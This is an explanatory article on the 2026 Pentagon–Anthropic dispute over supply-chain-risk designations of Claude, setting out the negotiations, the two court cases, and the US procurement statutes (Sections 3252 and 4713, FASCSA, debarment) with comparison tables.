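# Supply-chain-risk powers, AI companies and the control of powerful AI

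## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, a supply chain risk. The term refers to the danger that someone will interfere with a product or service the government relies on. US military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude AI models since 2024. The dispute began when the department asked for a contract that would let it use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that choose and attack human targets on their own.

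The Pentagon, which the administration and the court papers call the "Department of War," formally found Anthropic to be a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each finding, known as a designation, in a separate court. A judge in California struck down one designation in August 2026. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, and in late November Anthropic was still waiting to hear whether the full court would reconsider. The lawyers have argued mostly about procurement law and the Constitution, but the underlying dispute is over whether the company that built a powerful AI model or the government that bought it decides what the model may do once the government depends on it.

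### The parties and the product

Anthropic develops AI models, publishes research on their effects on society and argues publicly for AI safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conducted much of the negotiation himself. The main figures on the government's side are President Donald Trump, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael exchanged contract drafts with Amodei over the winter.

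Claude is a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Anthropic trains it on very large collections of data until it can respond to questions and instructions in ordinary language and, if a user connects it to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. An agency can contract for such a model directly with the developer, but it often gets the model through a prime contractor, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, which holds the contract with the agency and is responsible for the finished product. Agencies can also get models through cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out computing power. A company that supplies the prime contractor rather than the agency is a subcontractor. Because Claude reaches the Pentagon partly through other companies, an order against Anthropic also affects firms that are not part of the dispute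 but have built Claude into products they sell to the military.

A developer's usage policy is the set of contract terms that lists what customers may not do with its model. Anthropic had a separate, looser policy for the Pentagon's suppliers. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described that policy in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

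Lin's order is also the fullest public account of how the dispute arose. Many of its facts rest on statements by Anthropic's people that the government did not contest, so it may be closer to the company's view of events than to the Pentagon's.

### From first use to the deadline

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), an interim appeals court ruling. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon agency that vets contractors gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, cleared Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work.

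The largest direct agreement followed in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into work across the department. In August Anthropic and GSA announced another agreement, to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated the usage restrictions as a security problem up to that point, and its records do not mention a supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. The government's lawyers have since pointed to one earlier difficulty. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic changed the arrangement so that the agency could do its work. Lin saw nothing in the record to suggest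 that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

The restrictions became an issue in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace every restriction with a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

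From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Michael argued the point by email and exchanged draft language. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. In a later court declaration, Michael recalled a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He took this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy itself, and she interpreted the phone call as an offer to grant exceptions. Both descriptions fit the same offer, because Anthropic was willing to grant exceptions but the Pentagon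 would have to ask for them.

The disagreement became public. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement came under a heading that ended "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he gave *The New York Times* an interview on the subject. Newspapers cited unnamed sources in reports on the contract talks and quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both negotiators complained about the publicity.

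Another grievance concerned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Michael has said that an Anthropic executive questioned this use when talking to a software vendor, although in Michael's view the existing contract plainly allowed it. The government has not shown whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

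On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other Pentagon officials. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Heck says he did not call Anthropic's models unsafe or insecure. He closed by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

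Amodei responded publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

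### The two posts of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted a statement on Truth Social, his social media platform. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it would not dictate how the military fights its wars, a decision that belonged to the commander-in-chief and his appointees. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and of putting American lives at risk. He ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and said the government would not do business with the company again. The Pentagon and other agencies that already used the products had six months to phase them out. If Anthropic did not help during that period, Trump wrote, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil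 and criminal consequences". The court papers call this post the Presidential Directive.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a statement on X that the court papers call the Hegseth Directive. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and restated the Pentagon's position that it must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He mocked the company's "defective altruism", a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He claimed that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

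Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. He also declared, with immediate effect, that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin treated this ban as a secondary boycott, an order that third parties stop dealing with the target even in business unrelated to the government. Hegseth called the decision final and said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

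Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week. Within hours of the break, OpenAI, a rival developer, announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff dated 27 February, Amodei called the safeguards in the OpenAI agreement "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "just straight up lies". *The Information*, a technology news site, published the memo in an article that the government's index dates to 4 March.

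### The formal designations and the lawsuits

After the posts, Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March (the Michael memo). He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms of service and then became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) lets the defense secretary exclude a source from supplying national security systems, the information systems the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives agency heads a separate power to exclude a source.

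Anthropic received Hegseth's Section 3252 letter, dated 3 March, on 4 March. He had concluded that Claude presented a supply chain risk in the Pentagon's national security systems and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The exclusion took effect immediately, and Anthropic had thirty days to appeal to the department. The Pentagon also issued a notice under Section 4713, which is at issue in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case.

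Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei updated contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Lin found the email hard to reconcile with a memorandum of 2 March in which Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that Michael attributed the risk to Anthropic's terms, so a signed contract would have removed at least part of it. The talks produced no contract. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

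The D.C. Circuit recorded that by early April the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The Pentagon had not barred those contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, so the ban was narrower in practice than the one Hegseth had announced on X.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explained in its live coverage of a later hearing that there are two cases because the Pentagon invoked two supply chain powers. The company challenged the Section 3252 designation and both posts of 27 February in the federal district court in San Francisco. It challenged the Section 4713 designation directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit).

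According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Former service secretaries, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, several technology trade associations and a group of Catholic theologians also filed in support of the company. The docket lists one brief supporting the government, by Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

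The two courts ruled in opposite directions from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts Lin's 43-page first ruling for Anthropic with the four-page order in which the D.C. Circuit judges refused the company interim relief less than two weeks later. At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, pressed Anthropic's lawyer hard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They later ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. In California, Lin had meanwhile made her provisional order permanent and refused the government even a brief delay, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

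In the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the September decision a complete vindication, and Anthropic replied that another federal court had already found the parallel designation unlawful. The Pentagon did win, but not completely, because the court in California had ruled against its designation under Section 3252, as Anthropic said. However, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only once. While the Section 4713 designation stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, despite the California ruling.

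Anthropic has asked for rehearing en banc, in which all the active judges of the appeals court reconsider a three-judge panel's decision. The administration opposes the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

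The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which describes broader restrictions than the two limits Anthropic was insisting on in February.

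| Date (2026) | Court | Designation at issue | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Section 3252, with both posts | Judge Lin grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction | Washington Examiner; National Law Review |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | The panel refuses to suspend the designation but speeds up the case | D.C. Circuit |
| 19 May | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | The panel hears oral argument | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
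| 27 August | Northern District of California | Section 3252, with both posts | Judge Lin enters final judgment for Anthropic, strikes down the designation and issues a permanent injunction | National Law Review |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | The panel upholds the designation by two votes to one | Associated Press |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | Anthropic petitions for rehearing en banc | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
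| 18 November | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | The government asks the full court to refuse | Foretek |
| 20 November | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | The petition is still pending | Morse |

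## The laws that let the US government exclude a supplier

A US agency that no longer wants a product can usually stop buying it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor. Excluding a company altogether is harder, because procurement law generally requires agencies to hold open competitions and consider every qualified bidder, and prime contractors normally pick their own subcontractors. Congress has therefore passed several laws that let officials exclude a particular company from a competition or a subcontract. The laws differ in who decides, what the official must find, and whether the company can respond before it loses the business.

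### Section 3252

Congress wrote the first version of Section 3252 in 2010. In a passage Judge Lin quotes, the Senate committee behind the bill blamed "the globalization of the information technology industry" for leaving the Pentagon's systems and networks open to attack. The committee feared that suppliers could slip counterfeit or malicious code into them. Congress moved the provision into the permanent U.S. Code in 2018 and renumbered it as Section 3252 in 2021.

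The current text appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. It gives the power to the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. They may act on the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a covered system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. A covered system is a national security system. The power extends to covered items of supply, meaning information technology that the Pentagon buys for inclusion in such a system and whose corruption could put the system at risk. The Pentagon's regulation excludes equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, so the power would not normally cover a contractor's payroll software.

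The secretary can take three kinds of action: exclude a source that fails qualification standards on supply chain risk, exclude a bidder that scores unacceptably on supply chain risk when it is one of the award criteria, or stop a contractor from using a particular subcontractor. Each action must be part of a purchase for a covered system, and supply chain risk must already be a term of the competition or the contract. None of these actions is a general ban on dealing with a company.

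Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials of the department. He must then find in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify the relevant committees of Congress, give them a summary of the risk assessment behind the decision, and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them.

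Until December 2024, the statute also required the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer to recommend the exclusion jointly, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and security. The under secretary for acquisition had to concur in the secretary's findings, and the secretary could not delegate the decision below a service's top acquisition executive. Congress repealed all of these requirements. The Pentagon's own procurement regulation still requires the joint recommendation and the intelligence assessment, and Lin held the department to it, but the Pentagon can rewrite that regulation.

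Section 3252 gives the supplier no advance notice and no right to reply. Lin wrote that this is presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. The secretary may also withhold his reasons if he finds that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them would. Actions he takes under that secrecy power cannot be reviewed in a bid protest (a formal challenge to a contracting decision) before the Government Accountability Office, or in any federal court. In Anthropic's case, the government filed its whole record on the public docket, and the company could sue in an ordinary trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for contesting agency decisions.

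### Section 4713

Section 4713 is newer and much broader. Congress enacted it in December 2018 as part of FASCSA, one title of a larger law on technology security. The power was due to lapse after five years, but in 2022 Congress extended it to the end of 2033.

The head of any executive agency can use Section 4713, and the U.S. Code text expressly includes the Department of Defense, the Coast Guard and NASA. An agency head can delegate the decision, but only as far as one level below the deputy secretary. The risk may come from "any person", whereas Section 3252 requires an adversary. Section 4713 also ends its list of harmful acts with "otherwise manipulate" instead of Section 3252's "otherwise subvert". Much of the litigation has depended on these differences in wording.

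Section 4713 also covers a broader range of technology than Section 3252. It applies to information technology generally, including every type of cloud service, as well as telecommunications, the handling of controlled but unclassified government information, and any device, software or service that contains information technology. An agency could use it against a chatbot in a personnel office as readily as against software in a weapon. The agency head can take the same three kinds of action as under Section 3252, and can also find on supply chain grounds that the company is not a "responsible source", which in procurement law means it is unfit to receive the contract.

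The ordinary procedure has four steps:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action because they see a significant supply chain risk. They must review any risk assessment that the government's designated agency has made available.
2. The agency notifies the company, tells it as much about the grounds as national security and law enforcement allow, and gives it 30 days to object. The notice stays confidential until the agency head decides.
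3. The agency head considers the company's reply and consults the chief information security officer. He then finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and specifies which purchase or class of purchases it covers.
4. The agency head sends Congress the joint recommendation, a summary of any risk assessment and an account of the milder measures he considered.

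An agency head who determines that an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action can decide to exclude a company before notifying it or Congress, provided they carry out the exclusion within 60 days. They must report the exclusion to Congress within seven days of acting. As soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent interest, they must also notify the company, promptly consider its reply and amend the decision where appropriate. The urgent procedure still requires the joint recommendation and the finding on less intrusive measures.

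The statute does not define an urgent interest. Hegseth declared one in Anthropic's case (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). When the D.C. Circuit refused the company interim relief in April, it listed the meaning of the phrase among the case's "novel and difficult" questions (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026).

The law also requires agency heads to review their determinations every year and report to Congress on their use of the power. They may not exclude an otherwise qualified company solely because it is foreign-owned, but the law has no corresponding protection for American companies.

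A company has 60 days from the notice of an exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The case skips the trial court, and the appeals judges work mainly from the agency's record. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* traces the split in Anthropic's litigation to this rule (41 U.S.C. § 1327). No other appeals court hears these petitions, so a panel's interpretation of Section 4713 governs every agency and supplier unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

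### Government-wide orders and the contract clauses

FASCSA also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, the council recommends standards for managing supply chain risk and sets criteria for sharing information about it. It can also recommend that agencies stop buying from a company (exclusion) or take its products out of systems already using them (removal). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), three officials can turn such a recommendation into an order: the secretary of homeland security for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

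These orders are easy to confuse with decisions under Section 4713. The National Law Review, for example, refers to "the Anthropic FASCSA order". A Section 4713 decision needs no recommendation from the council and covers only purchases by the agency that makes it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that, according to Hegseth's letter, the Anthropic designation applies only to Pentagon procurements.

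Two clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's common rulebook for purchasing, apply FASCSA orders to federal contracts. Both come from an October 2023 interim rule. Under FAR 52.204-29, a company that submits an offer represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry and will not supply or use anything that an applicable order prohibits. If it cannot make that representation, it must disclose the prohibited product and can ask for a waiver.

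FAR 52.204-30 forbids a contractor to provide or use a prohibited product in performing the contract. During the contract, the contractor must check SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, for new orders at least every three months, and must report a prohibited product within three business days of finding it. Mayer Brown says the clause also applies to all subcontractors.

Whether the standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, covers Anthropic is less clear than most commentary suggests. The clause defines a FASCSA order as one that the three officials issue through the council process, and a Section 4713 determination is not issued that way. Mayer Brown and the National Law Review nevertheless say that the exclusion reaches contractors through this clause. The National Law Review also mentions agency directives, and contract modifications that name Anthropic. Both would bind a contractor even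 if the standard clause did not.

### Debarment and bans by name

The government usually keeps an unreliable company out of its work by debarring it under Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The grounds include fraud, serious breaches of earlier contracts, and any other cause serious enough to show that the company is not a responsible contractor. The regulation allows debarment only to protect the government, not to punish the company. A debarring official notifies the company and gives it 30 days to respond. If important facts are in dispute and no conviction or civil judgment has settled them, the company can appear with a lawyer and question the agency's witnesses. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years and applies across the executive branch. Suspension is a temporary exclusion used during an investigation. It takes effect immediately, and the company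 can contest it afterward. Even a proposal to debar stops new awards while the case is pending, so a company can lose business before it has a chance to respond.

TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in the Washington case, argues that the Pentagon effectively debarred Anthropic without the process debarment requires. The comparison is fair for the loss of Pentagon business, but debarment would have cut Anthropic off from every agency, and Congress gave Section 4713 its own procedure.

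Debarment may also not have stopped contractors from buying Claude. Lin pointed out that contractors cannot give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, which she thought suggested that ordinary rules could have dealt with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But the rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, so contractors could have kept buying the ordinary commercial version of Claude if it qualified.

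Congress can also name a company or a class of products in a statute. No official then has to make a finding, and the company gets no administrative hearing. Its main recourse is to argue in court that the law is unconstitutional. In 2022, for example, Congress passed a ban on certain semiconductors from three Chinese manufacturers (SMIC, YMTC and CXMT). The ban, printed in the U.S. Code in the notes to Section 4713, exempts equipment already in service, and several officials can grant waivers. Congress gave suppliers five years to adjust by delaying the ban until December 2027, whereas Hegseth's exclusion took effect immediately.

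| Power | Who decides | Test | Reach | Procedure | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Secretary of defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system; exclusion is necessary; no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Consultation, written findings, notice to Congress; Pentagon regulation adds an intelligence risk assessment; no hearing for the company | Federal district court, except for actions under the secrecy power |
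| Section 4713 | Head of an executive agency | Any person may sabotage or manipulate covered technology; same findings on necessity and less intrusive measures | That agency's purchases of information technology, broadly defined | Joint recommendation, notice to the company, 30 days to reply, written findings, notice to Congress; both notices can wait if the need is urgent | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
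| FASCSA exclusion or removal order | Secretary of defense or homeland security, or director of national intelligence | Supply chain risk as Section 4713 defines it | Agencies or systems under that official; can include products already installed | Council recommendation, notice to the company, 30 days to reply | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| Suspension and debarment | Agency's suspending and debarring official | Fraud, serious breach or other evidence that the company is not responsible | New contracts across the executive branch, and many subcontracts | Notice, 30 days to reply, and a hearing on some factual disputes; suspension comes first and the reply afterward | Federal district court |
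| Ban by statute | Congress | None beyond passing the law | Whatever the law specifies | Legislation; no hearing for the company | Constitutional challenge in federal court |

### How the government used these powers before 2026

The best-known exclusions of the past decade rested on laws other than the two statutes Hegseth invoked. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because of ties it saw between company officials and Russian intelligence. The department relied on its authority to issue binding cybersecurity directives and gave Kaspersky a chance to respond in writing. That December Congress banned the company's products across the whole government. Kaspersky argued that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids.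 The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in 2018 because it saw the ban as a way to protect federal networks.

Congress took the same approach to Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, in Section 889 of the defense authorization act it passed in August 2018. The ban also covers three other Chinese companies that make radios and surveillance cameras. Agencies may not buy the equipment or contract with a company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of its own systems, even if that use has nothing to do with federal work. A federal court in Texas dismissed Huawei's challenge in 2020.

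Section 889 is probably the nearest precedent for Hegseth's order that military contractors drop all business with Anthropic. But Congress imposed Section 889 through ordinary legislation, and it regulates what equipment a contractor uses. A contractor could still sell to Huawei, subject to export controls, while Hegseth's post prohibited "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, whether buying or selling.

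LexBlog records no public FASCSA order from the council process between the interim rule of October 2023 and September 2025. The first order was against Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data-protection products. According to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025), the order barred the intelligence agencies from buying or using Acronis products. It also required them to remove those already on their systems and on systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, a tightly restricted category of intelligence. The General Services Administration then delisted the products.

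According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the order also named Acronis's subsidiaries and affiliates and barred contractors from supplying their products to the covered agencies under new or modified contracts. The order has no end date, and LexBlog notes that it gives no reason for the exclusion. Because outsiders cannot tell what kind of evidence the director of national intelligence thought sufficient, the order is little help as a precedent for Anthropic's case.

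The US government has restricted Chinese AI developers mostly by other means. After DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use it, and NASA and other agencies blocked it on their devices. They were worried mainly about security and about user data reaching China. These decisions covered the agencies' own networks and needed no formal finding against the supplier. In December 2025 Congress directed the Pentagon to keep its systems free of AI from DeepSeek and from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The Pentagon had also added Tencent, which develops AI models among many other products, to its list of what it considers Chinese military companies in January 2025.

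Anthropic's defenders often say that no American company had received a supply chain risk designation before, and the public record supports them. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the Section 3252 designation unprecedented, and Lawfare describes the power as rarely used. But the public record is incomplete by design, because both statutes allow classified determinations and classified notices to Congress, and Section 3252 also lets the secretary withhold his reasons and keep notifications to other agencies confidential. According to Morgan Lewis, even the Acronis order, which the government published, took effect on 11 July 2025, about two months before it appeared on SAM.gov. The government could have secretly designated an American company earlier, though nothing suggests that it did.

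The claim also depends on which companies count as American. The bans on Kaspersky and Huawei also covered their US-incorporated subsidiaries, because those subsidiaries had foreign parents. Anthropic is the first company known to have been designated a supply chain risk without a foreign parent or any alleged link to a foreign government.

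## What counts as a supply chain risk

Anthropic told the Pentagon openly what it would not let Claude do. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit therefore both had to decide whether a restriction that the customer knows about can make a company a supply chain risk, or whether Congress was concerned only with hidden threats such as sabotage and malicious code. They reached different answers, but they were interpreting different statutory language.

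### The two definitions

Lin quoted Section 3252's definition of supply chain risk in full in her opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The National Law Review and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) give the main parts of Section 4713's definition. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group that joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

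| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Target | The design, integrity, operation or maintenance (among other things) of a national security system | The design, integrity or operation (among other things) of covered information technology |
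| Effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the technology's operation, among other effects |

The two lists of harmful acts begin with the same words, and a supplier that planted malicious code in a Pentagon network could meet both definitions. But one definition covers only an "adversary", meaning an opponent, who might "subvert" a system, meaning undermine it. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a system, and that includes a friendly American company. "Manipulate" is ambiguous, since a fraudster manipulates accounts but a crane operator also manipulates a load. Section 4713 probably covers Anthropic's open restrictions if the word has its neutral meaning, but probably doesn't if the word has its sinister one.

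### Judge Lin on "adversary" and "subvert"

The government gave Lin two reasons for calling Anthropic a risk under Section 3252. Michael argued in his memo that the contract terms were themselves the risk. He wrote that Anthropic, by insisting on "unreasonably restrictive terms", was trying to give itself "an operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition" in the statute.

Lin rejected that argument because she read the definition as directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A buyer can read a contract term, argue about it and refuse to sign, but can't do that with a flaw hidden in the product. The Senate committee's 2010 report, with its concern about counterfeit and malicious code, supported her reading. So did the Pentagon's 2012 instructions, which described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists,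 or other hostile elements". Those instructions do not bind a later secretary, but they show how the department understood the power soon after Congress granted it.

In court, the government's lawyers relied more on distrust of Anthropic. They argued that the company's hostile public statements, and its questions about how the military had used Claude, created a risk that it would resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way in negotiations. Lin found no explanation of how such statements and questions would lead to sabotage. Anthropic had defended its restrictions openly and described the talks as "cordial", and the executive who asked about the operation had done nothing further. She thought it would be surprising for months of such negotiations to end in sabotage.

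On this claim, the government did not argue that anything unique to Anthropic's technology made it more dangerous. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms. Judge Lin held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly, even if this makes the department doubt its trustworthiness. She called the government's interpretation "breathtakingly broad". The secretary may use the power only when it is "necessary" to reduce supply chain risk, and that condition would mean little if he could apply the label to any supplier he considered arrogant. That reading would also let him avoid the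 protections that contractors have under other procurement laws.

The government's best answer was that courts should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about security. The statute covers the risk that an adversary "may" act, and competent saboteurs leave little evidence in advance. Lin replied that even the greatest deference requires the government to state some reason for suspecting a covert act, and she found none. The difficulty of finding evidence in advance does not help the government much, because it applies equally to every supplier and so cannot justify singling out one.

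Her interpretation still leaves the Pentagon considerable discretion, because she did not hold that an adversary must be foreign. An American company could presumably qualify if the Pentagon had evidence that it was planning sabotage or that a hostile state controlled it.

### The appeals court majority on "manipulate"

In the Washington case, Anthropic argued that Congress wrote Section 4713 to guard against "[h]ostile nation states and other bad actors", and that Anthropic was an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. It also argued that, because the statute's list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, "otherwise manipulate" at the end must mean something similarly malicious. Courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it.

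Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, disagreed. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition depends on motive. The National Law Review adds that the majority looked at both places where "manipulate" appears, among the harmful acts and among their effects, and found that the word does not uniformly suggest bad intent.

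The text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "extract data" or "manipulate", which suggests that it would have required malice for those acts too if it had wanted to. Congress had also used "adversary" and "subvert" in the older statute and chose other words in 2018. But it might have written "any person" to cover criminals and disloyal employees as well as foreign governments, without meaning to cover a supplier who acts openly and in good faith.

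Katsas then applied the neutral meaning to Claude. Anthropic deliberately shapes how the model works by training it to refuse some of what users ask. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called this manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk. He also wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but under the majority's interpretation the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

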